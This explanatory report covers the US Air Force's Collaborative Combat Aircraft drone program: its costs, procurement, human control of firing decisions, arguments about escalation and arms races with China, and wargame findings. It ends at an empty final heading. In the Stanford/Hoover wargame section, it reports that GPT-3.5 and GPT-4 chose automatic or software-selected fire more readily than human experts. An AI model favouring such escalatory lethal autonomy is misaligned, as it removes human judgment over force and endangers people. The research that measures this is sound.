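# US Collaborative Combat Aircraft: the debate over escalation, strategic stability and an arms race with China

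## The aircraft program and the concerns about it

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters. They carry air-to-air missiles. Software flies them, and a pilot in one of the fighters directs them. In June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to produce the first of them. It eventually wants about 1,000, mainly for a possible war with China over Taiwan.

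Supporters expect such a fleet to deter a Chinese attack. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that fleets of this kind would make a crisis harder to control. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Supporters and critics also disagree about whether a CCA is an autonomous weapon.

### Why the Air Force wants them

The Air Force's fighters are old, and it has too few of them for the war it is planning for. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the average fighter was about 30 years old and the fleet was less than half its 1990 size. General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, warned in September 2021 that this fleet would not succeed in plausible scenarios for a Taiwan Strait conflict. Replacing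 it with more crewed aircraft is slow and expensive. An F-35 stealth fighter arrives two or three years after the Air Force orders it, and recent ones have cost $80 million to $110 million each.

A CCA needs no cockpit, life support or ejection seat. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until January 2025, estimated its price at $25 million to $30 million. Goldston's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* puts that at about a tenth of the original estimate for a next-generation crewed fighter. The actual price is secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, would say only that the service is meeting or beating its goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly under $30 million. At that price, the Air Force can buy about three CCAs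 for the price of one F-35, each with missiles that the crewed fighter does not have to carry. CCAs can also scout, jam radars and strike targets on the ground.

The Air Force can also afford to lose some CCAs, though how many is less clear. An earlier research program on cheap combat drones aimed for $3 million per aircraft. A CCA costs up to ten times that, about as much as an MQ-9 Reaper, the large propeller drone that the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. CSIS warned that the Air Force's habit of adding features could push the price up further. But arguments about escalation rely far more on the fact that no pilot dies when a CCA goes down than on its price.

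### From research projects to production

The Air Force was already describing drones as "loyal wingmen" in a 2009 plan (Moscioni, 2025, *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*). Later, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had eight companies write software for simulated dogfights. One program decisively beat a skilled fighter pilot in the simulator, and DARPA's researchers then moved on to test flights in a modified F-16. CSIS counts six research projects that led up to CCA and calculated that spending on CCA in its first two years would exceed what all six had spent in ten years.

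In April 2024 the Air Force picked General Atomics and Anduril over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build test aircraft. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A and Anduril built the YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype and is dropped in production). Both began flight tests in 2025. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after takeoff, and General Atomics' aircraft were grounded for about six weeks before flying again with a software fix. The Air Force had invited all five original bidders to compete again for production, and Helfrich said the crash did not affect the production decision.

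That decision came on June 17, 2026. In the U.S. Air Force's official announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of buying more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. The announcement also keeps officials' earlier figure of 1,000 as the eventual aim, without a date. The near-term goal has grown since 2024, when Kendall told Congress to expect just over 100 aircraft delivered or on order by September 2029. The gap between the near-term and eventual goals matters for the strategic debate because the large fleets that worry critics, and that supporters count on, are not expected until the 2030s.

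The Air Force Materiel Command announced in February this year that the program had begun to integrate weapons, starting with flights in which an inert missile stays attached to the aircraft. Anduril's aircraft fired a missile from under its wing in July. In November, General Atomics' aircraft launched an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, from an internal bay. Both aircraft fired at digital targets in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, as Minadeo reported in *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The shots tested whether the aircraft can release and launch a missile safely. Because the targets were digital, they did little to test the harder problem of finding a real opponent and telling it apart from a friendly or civilian aircraft.

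Both types are due to take part in Emerald Flag this December, an exercise the Air Force describes as a step toward bringing CCAs into its inventory. The service has declined to discuss its test plans and says it will release only limited details afterwards.

Congress has not finished deciding the program's funding for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs, its first request for purchase rather than development funds, plus $150 million in advance for purchases in 2028. It also wants roughly $1.37 billion for continued development, up from $827 million the year before, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* noted that the budget documents did not include the number of aircraft. At $30 million each, the $996.5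 million would buy about 33 if spent on nothing else.

Counting spare parts as well, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives a total request of $2.58 billion. Two years earlier the Air Force had expected to need only $1.65 billion for 2027, by the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. Congress handles such requests twice, in one bill that authorizes programs and another that provides the cash:

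| Step in Congress | CCA funding, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Air Force request | $2.58 billion |
| House authorization bill (passed July 22) | $2.44 billion |
| Senate Armed Services Committee authorization bill | $2.58 billion |
| House Appropriations Committee bill | $2.54 billion |

The deepest of these cuts is about 5 percent. For the purchase of aircraft alone, the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* shows $977 million, about $20 million below the request. As of September 3, Congress had passed neither the authorization nor the appropriation, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its fiscal 2027 bills only on November 16. Its defense bill would also pay for multiyear contracts to build more AIM-120 missiles, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. These contracts matter to the aircraft program because extra aircraft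 add little without extra missiles to carry.

A second version, Increment 2, is at the concept stage. Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman* that this stage could end by May 2027. Increment 2 may be more complicated than the first version and harder for radar to detect.

### What the pilot decides and what the software decides

The Air Force can buy the airframe from one company and the mission autonomy software, which carries out the aircraft's tactics, from another. Six vendors may sell it that software. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Every vendor must use a common set of government-owned interfaces so that its software can run on either aircraft.

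Under DARPA's division of labor, which Moscioni applies to CCA, a person may set the overall plan of the engagement, choose and rank the targets, and pick the weapon, while the software handles the details of maneuver and tactics. In a missile attack on that pattern, the pilot would designate an enemy aircraft and approve the shot, the software would fly the CCA into a firing position, and the missile, once launched, would home in on the target using its own radar. The Air Force needs this autonomy because a person flying an F-35 in combat has no attention to spare for remote-controlling several other jets.

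The word "may" in DARPA's description permits a human decision without requiring one. But the Air Force calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", and CSIS described a design in 2024 that gives people exclusive control over selecting and engaging targets. Minadeo's report on this year's missile shots does not identify who authorized the launches, so the tests add little to what is publicly known about human control.

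The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes homing missiles, which have steered themselves for some 70 years. A CCA that waits for a pilot to choose the target is therefore semi-autonomous under the directive, no matter how much of the flying it does itself.

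The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. CSIS describes this review as an exhaustive analysis that needs the signatures of three of the six most powerful people in the department. As of 2024, the government had not said whether CCA would go through it. The directive is internal policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

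For CCA, the two categories differ little in engineering terms. CSIS judges that letting the software choose targets could be "a relatively minor software update", though getting it approved would be a large bureaucratic and political undertaking. The Air Force has deliberately made the software easy to replace, so nobody can tell from the aircraft itself whether a person or the software decides to fire, and the answer could change between 2026 and 2032. A pilot who must approve each shot also needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. A commander who is losing aircraft because their links are down would have a strong reason to want the software to choose targets.

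### Stability, escalation and three concerns

Strategic stability means that rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build weapons (arms race stability). Two countries whose bombers stand on exposed airfields have poor crisis stability, because whichever attacks first can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. Arms race stability is poor when each side thinks it has to buy more weapons because of what the other has bought.

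Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Governments often choose it, but the debate over CCA is mostly about two kinds they do not choose. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned event. In August 1940 German crews, apparently lost, bombed central London against orders. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany had begun a sustained bombing campaign against London. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces in Korea pushed north toward the Chinese border to finish the war with North Korea, but their advance brought China into it. If a software fault made a drone shoot down the wrong aircraft, any resulting escalation would be accidental. It would be inadvertent if the drone did exactly what its commander wanted, but close to something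 the other side cared about more than he realized.

Critics of autonomous weapons raise three concerns that bear on CCA:

- **Pace.** Software reacts faster than people do, so fighting between two partly automated forces could outrun the leaders who are supposed to control it. The extreme case is a "flash war", in which opposing systems set each other off before anyone can intervene.
- **Unintended escalation.** Armed aircraft with nobody on board could start or widen a conflict by malfunctioning, or because commanders send them on missions too risky for a pilot.
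- **Arms race.** American purchases could push China, which showed a wingman drone of its own in 2024, to build more and to field it before it is reliable, and Chinese purchases could do the same to the United States.

Few published critiques address CCA by name. The 2024 CSIS paper, one of the more detailed outside assessments of the program, raises concerns about cost, a schedule that delivers few aircraft before 2030, and whether CCA counts as an autonomous weapon. Moscioni mentions technical faults, ethics and pilots' trust in the software. The writing on escalation is mostly about drones or autonomous weapons as a class, and parts of it apply to CCA better than others. Findings about how governments react to the loss of a drone apply because CCA has no pilot aboard. Warnings about machines that pick their own targets apply in full only if the Air Force lets the software choose targets.

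## Arguments from strategic theory, and the replies of deterrence analysts

Many critics of autonomous weapons worry about swarms of drones that choose their own targets, while the analysts who answer them mostly want to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

### Machines that react faster than people

Altmann and Sauer (2017) make the flash war argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They reason that every military has a motive to let software make the decision to fire, because a drone that decides for itself can react faster than one that waits for a remote operator. (Altmann is a physicist and Sauer a political scientist, and both belonged to a group that works for arms control on military robots.) They then imagine a crisis in which two forces with autonomous drones operate close together. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, because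 waiting could mean destruction. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn for an attack, and open fire. The other side's software would fire back. Neither side could rehearse this beforehand, because neither has the other's software.

Their evidence comes from commerce. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped cause a plunge in American stock prices, which automatic trading halts stopped. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, made the same comparison in Foreign Policy (2018) and pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of those halts. The superpowers survived their false alarms during the Cold War because officers had 10 to 30 minutes to double-check a warning of ballistic missiles, and hours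 for bombers.

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines a related argument that Horowitz, a political scientist, published in 2019. He traces the danger to faster operations and weaker human control over battlefield decisions. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he adds that a country fighting at machine speed may win faster but also lose faster, which gives its leaders reason to be nervous before any shots are fired.

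For CCA, the simplest reply is that the software does not have the authority this scenario requires. The Air Force has also moved toward tighter control. In early 2023 its leaders wanted CCAs that could operate "untethered". By late 2024, according to Browne, Harp and colleagues in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, they wanted line-of-sight radio links to a crewed aircraft, and a CCA that lost its link would by default fly home. Under that rule, a jammed CCA would leave the fight rather than continue on its own. Even Michael Klare, a peace-studies scholar and one of the more alarmed critics, describes CCA in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (2024) as part of a team that human commanders oversee. His worst fears are about self-directed swarms that might invent tactics nobody programmed.

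This reply has merit, but it has two weaknesses. First, the pilot sees much of the battle through software. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgment. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defense system's ability to tell friend from foe led to fatal attacks on friendly aircraft. Horowitz also cites an experiment in which people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. A pilot with seconds to approve a CCA's shot could make the same kind of mistake.

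The other weakness is that American rules bind only American aircraft. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to do so. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to cases where both sides have autonomous weapons. If only China's aircraft could fire without a person's approval, they could still start a fight by mistake, but a pilot would have to approve each American response.

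A broader reply is that people, not aircraft, decide whether to go to war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested this with two crisis games in 2023, in which 29 players with at least ten years' national security experience managed a confrontation between fictional nuclear powers. Only one group knew how much AI its rival used. The two groups chose similar overall strategies, saw similar nuclear risks and looked for ways to slow the crisis down. CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Carnegie Corporation paid for the work.

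The games don't support so strong a conclusion. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so CSIS could test the effect of knowing about a rival's AI but had no group facing a rival without AI for comparison. The players also picked their moves from a menu after discussion, so nothing in the games could happen at machine speed. The groups did differ in one case. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the group that didn't know about its AI hit back harder.

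Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues at RAND's Project Air Force, a research center that the Air Force funds, are more worried than CSIS. In *Disrupting Deterrence*, they judge that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, but that several interacting forms of automation carry "very significant risks". A war that escapes human control seems unlikely with CCA as the Air Force now describes it. A brief, mistaken exchange of missiles is easier to imagine, and leaders would then have to decide how to respond while dead pilots or wrecked aircraft were already in the news.

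### The advantage of striking first

Altmann and Sauer also argue that autonomous weapons encourage surprise attack because the attacker risks no lives, spends little and can overwhelm the defense from many directions at once. They say that none of these factors is new or decisive alone, but that the combination matters. Their argument fits swarms of small drones better than CCA, which are the size of aircraft. They acknowledge that existing air defenses can shoot down drones that large.

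CCA's effect on the incentive to strike first depends largely on where the aircraft are based. *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World*, a report by Clark and Patt from the Hudson Institute think tank, cites a wargame in which China destroyed 200 to 500 American aircraft in about three weeks, nearly 90 percent of them on the ground. An air force this exposed invites attack, and its own commanders have reason to use their aircraft before they lose them. Supporters of dispersal reply that having more aircraft, spread over more airfields, gives an attacker less to gain.

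In an illustration with invented numbers, an attacker has enough missiles to close two air bases and destroy everything parked there. The defender has 40 fighters and may add 80 CCAs, for a total of 120 aircraft.

| Where the aircraft are (invented numbers) | Destroyed in the first strike | What the defender has left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 fighters on two bases | 40 (100%) | Nothing |
| 120 aircraft spread evenly over ten sites | 24 (20%) | 32 fighters and 64 CCAs |
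| 120 aircraft on the original two bases | 120 (100%) | Nothing |
| 40 fighters on two bases, 80 CCAs on eight other sites | 40 (33%) | 80 CCAs with no fighters to direct them |

The gain comes entirely from dispersing the CCAs. If they share the fighters' two bases, the same attack destroys three times as many aircraft, and striking first becomes more tempting than before. In the last row, two-thirds of the aircraft survive, but as long as CCAs need a radio link to a crewed fighter nearby, they are of little use until more fighters arrive. Dispersing them therefore helps only if the Air Force also disperses the crewed fighters.

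The calculation also assumes that each of the ten sites is as hard to close as a main base, but small airstrips usually have less protection. If the missiles that could close two main bases could close five airstrips instead, the attacker would destroy 60 of the 120 aircraft. Clark and Patt doubt that dispersal can keep up with China's missile production, because China can build more missiles for less than the United States and its allies would spend to open more airfields. Local residents may also object to military flights, and each site needs fuel, weapons and repair crews.

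McNally (2025), in *The Affordable Mass the Air Force Is Looking For Is Hiding in Plain Sight*, notes that using CCAs this way brings its own burden of keeping hundreds of unfamiliar aircraft on islands close to China, with people to maintain, refuel, update and launch them. McNally works for a government contractor and prefers a smaller drone that existing aircraft launch in the air, but the requirements he lists for CCAs do not depend on that preference.

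A harder problem is that the larger fleet could give the rival a new reason to attack first after dispersal has removed another. If it takes 20 aircraft to close one of the rival's bases, again using invented numbers, the United States could threaten two bases at once with 40 fighters and six with 120 aircraft. If the rival has only six bases, its generals may decide that a first strike destroying a fifth of the American force is a poor option but still better than waiting.

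The first CCAs carry air-to-air missiles and could not close an air base by themselves, but they could clear the way for bombers that can. Mazarr and colleagues advise the Air Force to study its rivals' perceptions before it studies the technology. That advice fits here because the same 120 aircraft can make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on what Chinese planners think they are for.

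### Cheap losses and deterrence by denial

Leaders hesitate to send pilots where they may die, so one argument holds that governments will order missions with uncrewed aircraft that they would otherwise have refused. Altmann and Sauer quote Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other countries' territory. They concede that a low price does not by itself make anyone more likely to use a weapon. The stronger part of the case is that the absence of a pilot removes a political reason for caution, which applies fully to CCA. The argument about low price applies less well to an aircraft that costs nearly $30 million.

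Deterrence analysts draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. To convince China, they argue, the United States needs aircraft that it can afford to lose and would really send into danger, because a fleet too valuable to risk would not deter an attack.

In *To Counter China, America's Next CCA Needs a Different Mission*, Malandrino (2026), of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, argues that the second version of CCA should guard tankers and radar planes. American fighters depend on these planes, which China has built very long-range missiles to shoot down. He assumes that the United States would commit two-thirds of its 1,780 fighters, or about 1,187, and would need 400 of them as guards. That would leave 787 for other missions, against 1,305 Chinese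 fighters. He calls this a Chinese advantage of nearly two to one, though it is closer to 1.7 to one. If 400 CCAs took over guard duty, the two sides would be almost level.

He also calculates that 150 CCAs with four to six missiles each would add 600 to 900 missiles to the force, enough for 300 to 450 attacks at two missiles per target, though not every attack would succeed. These figures assume an aircraft that does not exist yet. Malandrino estimates that the first version will probably carry two missiles, so 150 of them would add 300 missiles, enough for 150 attacks. The swap that brings the two sides level needs 400 CCAs, well beyond the 150 or so that the Air Force plans to have by 2030. Malandrino is also writing about how to win an air war, and he leaves readers to judge whether a better chance of winning would keep China from starting one.

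Clark and Patt also argue for denial, but mostly with systems cheaper than CCA. The force they would place nearest to China consists largely of drones and anti-aircraft missiles on trucks and barges. Patt is a former deputy director of a DARPA office that promoted linking many cheap systems together. An earlier Hudson study estimated that such a force, together with bombers and submarines, could cut American losses from as much as 90 percent to 18 percent. This work supports denial as a strategy but is weak evidence for CCA in particular.

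Grieco and Bremer (2025), in *The Future of Airpower Is Denial*, published by Lawfare, go further and count CCA among the expensive aircraft that the Air Force should rely on less. They mainly criticize the Air Force's habit of fighting for control of the sky from the start. To control the air over Taiwan, American forces would have to deal with the anti-aircraft missiles along China's coast, and as losses mounted, commanders would press to bomb the launchers and command centers on the mainland. Because China mixes its conventional and nuclear command systems, Beijing could mistake a raid meant to protect American pilots for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. This kind of inadvertent escalation could happen without any software malfunction.

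Under their alternative, American and allied forces would first concentrate on keeping China from controlling the air, using mobile missiles and large numbers of cheap drones away from the mainland. China would then have to choose whether to widen the war by striking American or allied bases. By this reasoning, the risk from CCA depends a good deal on its mission. A CCA guarding a tanker over the Pacific threatens only forces that attack the tanker, while one escorting bombers toward a radar site in Fujian is part of the offensive that Grieco and Bremer warn about. Malandrino recommends using CCA to guard tankers, but suggests that his CCA might also escort strike aircraft into areas they cannot now enter.

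So aircraft that commanders are more willing to lose can both discourage an invasion and encourage smaller provocations. Mazarr and colleagues think drones working with precision weapons could help stop an advancing force, but could also make hostile acts short of war more frequent. An invasion is a huge gamble that a stronger defense might well prevent. Having no pilot to lose would be most likely to change the small decisions that commanders make every week, such as whether to send an aircraft to shadow a rival's patrol.

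### Nuclear weapons and the losing side

Klare (2023), in *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer*, assumes that China and the United States will both field many drones. Klare argues that neither would then win a war quickly. The drones would destroy much of what other weapons had missed, until one side faced catastrophic defeat and was strongly tempted to use nuclear weapons.

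He draws on two wargames from 2022 about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the CSIS game, which barred nuclear weapons, China lost and all sides suffered terrible losses. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, allowed nuclear weapons in its game. As their invasion failed, the Chinese team threatened to use them, then set one off near Hawaii as a warning.

Klare concedes that neither game specifically dealt with autonomous weapons, which is a serious gap. The second game suggests that a government losing a major war may resort to nuclear weapons, but it gives no reason to think that losing to drones is more dangerous than losing to submarines or crewed bombers. Taken on its own, Klare's argument counts against any effective defense of Taiwan, with or without drones. The risk he describes is a real drawback of deterrence by denial, which prevents a war only if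 the attacker believes beforehand that an attack would fail.

Horowitz's argument about automation depends on speed. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think may adopt more dangerous nuclear postures, such as planning to launch on warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed, or authorizing field commanders in advance to fire. Horowitz also gives the best reply to this argument, which is that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat and for having little time, so even a rapid loss need not undermine nuclear deterrence. He expects a country to take fewer risks with automation the more confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

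He allows that the case is more complicated when a country mixes its nuclear and conventional command systems, as Grieco and Bremer say China does. An ordinary air campaign against such a country can unintentionally endanger its nuclear forces. Horowitz thinks the evidence to settle the wider dispute does not exist yet. Klare's fear about CCA is therefore best founded where the aircraft help attack the Chinese mainland, and much less so where they defend the airspace around Taiwan.

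### Doubts about the software

In 2025, Browne and colleagues, four Air Force officers with long experience flying drones and stealth fighters, questioned whether the aircraft will work, which nearly everyone else in this debate assumes. They raise three problems.

The first is perception. In DARPA's simulated dogfights, the winning program received perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, but the human pilot did not. Later test flights in a modified F-16 also relied on the opposing aircraft sharing its data. A real enemy will not share its data, and real sensors sometimes show friendly aircraft as hostile or show aircraft that do not exist. A good pilot can tell when sensor data makes no sense, but the officers had seen no evidence that software could.

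The second problem is a lack of training data. Air combat is so rare that the officers could name only two recent occasions, in 1999 and 2017, when an American pilot shot down a crewed fighter. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of.

The third is deception. Researchers have used small stickers to make image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and subtle changes to radar images to make similar software misidentify military vehicles up to 64 percent of the time. Software fooled in this way often reports high confidence in its wrong answer.

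The weakest part of the officers' case is their claim that these are limits of the technology itself, which time and money may not overcome. They rely on the troubles of self-driving cars, although Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities when they wrote. AI has also become far better at unfamiliar problems since then. But that progress doesn't provide records of combat against Chinese fighters or stop China from designing decoys. Their criticism of the radio link also stands. An enemy who shoots down one crewed fighter could put all the CCAs it directs out of action, so pilots directing several drones become more valuable targets.

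This year's public tests do not settle the matter, because no enemy was trying to hide from the aircraft or mislead them. April's crash is better evidence about basic flying than about judgment in combat. Still, the missile shots were real progress, and McNally's prediction that the first CCAs would not matter before 2030 looks less certain than it did last December.

If the doubts about the software are right, they weaken the supporters' case and strengthen the critics'. Software that loses track of the enemy adds little to a defense, and a Chinese planner who knew of the weakness would have less reason to call off an invasion. The same fault could lead a CCA to identify a civilian airliner or a patrolling Chinese aircraft as a target for the pilot controlling it. Very good software would strengthen deterrence and make such mistakes less likely, but it would also make commanders more willing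 to let it fire on its own, which would bring back the risk of a flash war.

Browne and colleagues also question the studies behind the program. They cite material from a CCA wargame by the Mitchell Institute, a think tank belonging to the Air & Space Forces Association, as an example of analysis that assumes extra sensors and missiles are valuable in themselves. They wanted the Air Force to buy only enough early CCAs for experiments until the software had been shown to work under realistic conditions. The Air Force decided in June to start production. Horowitz thinks a new military technology is most dangerous early on, when its users trust it more than its performance justifies. The first CCA squadrons could enter service during such a period.

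## What wargames and experiments found

Researchers test these arguments with wargames because they cannot run the same crisis twice, once with drones and once without. In a wargame, people play out an invented conflict while researchers record what they decide and why. This can show that a decision is plausible, but it cannot predict what real leaders will do. Of the five studies most relevant to the debate, only a wargame by the Mitchell Institute was about CCA. The others involved an older drone, a ship's defenses or uncrewed forces in general.

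### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The best evidence that drones can calm a crisis comes from political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. He hypothesizes that states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint." In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this on 28 people with military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations center and had 30 minutes to propose a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. The fictional country of Katunia had shot it down over an American ally's territory, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunia's side of the border.

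For four of the teams, the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator, a propeller drone flown remotely from the ground. For the other three, it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard were dead, but the scenario was otherwise the same.

| What teams proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the crash site | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
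| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The split over strikes is unlikely to be due to luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever the aircraft, the chance of all three being in the crewed group was 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistics and relies more on what the players said. Players on the drone teams joked about the empty cockpit, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

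The drone teams still proposed diplomatic protests, a higher state of alert and a show of force in response to the loss, because they feared that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. One team wanted fighters to escort later drone flights, which would have put pilots within reach of the missiles that had just shot down a drone.

The crewed teams were responding to four deaths as well as to a different kind of aircraft. To separate the two effects, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar shootdown and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Each officer, answering alone, chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even compared with the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued. This format made the survey less realistic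 than the games, but its larger sample makes the main result more believable.

The same restraint can encourage attacks. In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot at a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. In *Game of Drones* (2019), he also expected states to send drones into rivals' airspace more often. He still concludes that drones help control escalation, but whether they do depends on how much more often rivals shoot at them. As a hypothetical example, if losing a drone were a tenth as likely to bring a military strike as losing a crewed aircraft, but rivals shot down drones ten times as often, the number of strikes would be the same.

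Some of the restraint would probably carry over to CCAs. But a CCA costs nearly $30 million, compared with just over $4 million for a Predator, and carries some of the Air Force's newest software. One player on a drone team said the loss of an "extremely sensitive aircraft" could justify sending special forces or bombing the wreckage. Lin-Greenberg expects countries to show less restraint if repeated losses seriously weaken their forces. A small fleet of CCAs could reach that point quickly.

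The Predator was also flying alone, whereas a CCA normally flies with a crewed fighter, so an attack on the formation could kill a pilot. Because the players were American, the games do not show how Chinese leaders would react to losing a drone. They do not cover an armed CCA shooting down a Chinese fighter either, because the Predator scenario could not produce that case. China would then have lost a crewed aircraft, and if Chinese officers think as the American players did, they would want to strike back.

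### Letting the software fire

In a RAND Corporation game, by contrast, the fighting escalated until it killed people. Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the strongest power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anybody caring, but she said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature."

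In the resulting report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation that people could not manage. The players had set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment. Giving a machine more freedom to fire can work as a threat because it makes the owner look less able to back down, but it also leaves less time to correct a mistake. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

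RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest a reason. If Americans retaliate harder when a crew is killed, an attacker has more to fear from hitting a crewed aircraft. Drones would then deter less for the same reason that losing one is less provocative. But RAND did not find that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones necessarily looks like a weaker commitment to allies. Weaker deterrence is less of a problem for CCA than for drones that patrol alone, because CCA are meant to add to crewed fighters rather than replace them.

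RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. Every country in the scenario had autonomous systems and there was no matching game without them, so it is unclear whether the players would have escalated anyway. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a crisis game between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation.

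Stanford University and its Hoover Institution ran a larger game about the decision to let software fire. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams (an earlier version of the paper reported 107 experts in 21 teams). The players acted as senior American officials in an imagined crisis in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and some had fired light weapons at a helicopter. The group's commander wanted permission to use a new AI system that linked the defenses of all his ships.

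The teams could let the software choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fired, or leave both decisions to people. They could also order the ships to hold fire. They knew that full autonomy would make the system 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat, but that the president wanted to avoid escalation. Lamparth and colleagues do not state what share of the human teams chose automatic fire, but they also ran the game with language models. The human teams were less inclined than GPT-3.5 to choose automatic fire and less inclined than GPT-4 to let software pick targets while people fired.

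Some teams learned that the system had judged threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and others were told 95 to 99 percent. In the earlier version of the paper, this difference had no statistically clear effect on the human teams' choices, although there was a hint of one. Better crew training had no clear effect either. With only 21 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. If experts do pay little attention to accuracy, that is a serious problem, because a system that judged 300 approaching boats and aircraft would make about three mistakes at 99 percent accuracy and about 90 at 70 percent.

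In the second half of the game, whatever a team had recommended, a destroyer linked to the AI system mistakenly fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. In one version, China then claimed control over the sea and air around Taiwan. In the other, it protested and announced exercises but withdrew its boats from around the carrier group. The teams' responses to the misfire depended on how China reacted.

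A team that had chosen aggressive options before the misfire had a 94 percent chance of doing so afterwards, compared with 65 percent for a team that had chosen restraint. Both figures overstate how aggressive the players were, because the researchers counted every option after the misfire as aggressive, including gathering intelligence, except diplomacy and economic incentives. The difference between the two groups is more informative and suggests that people brought their existing attitudes into the crisis.

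No team faced a human error for comparison, so the game cannot show whether a mistake by software is more dangerous than the same mistake by a sailor. The weapon was also a defensive system on ships rather than an aircraft. CCA as the Air Force describes it is closest to the option in which people choose the target and decide whether to fire, but a software update could move it toward either of the other options.

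### Rules for encounters between drones

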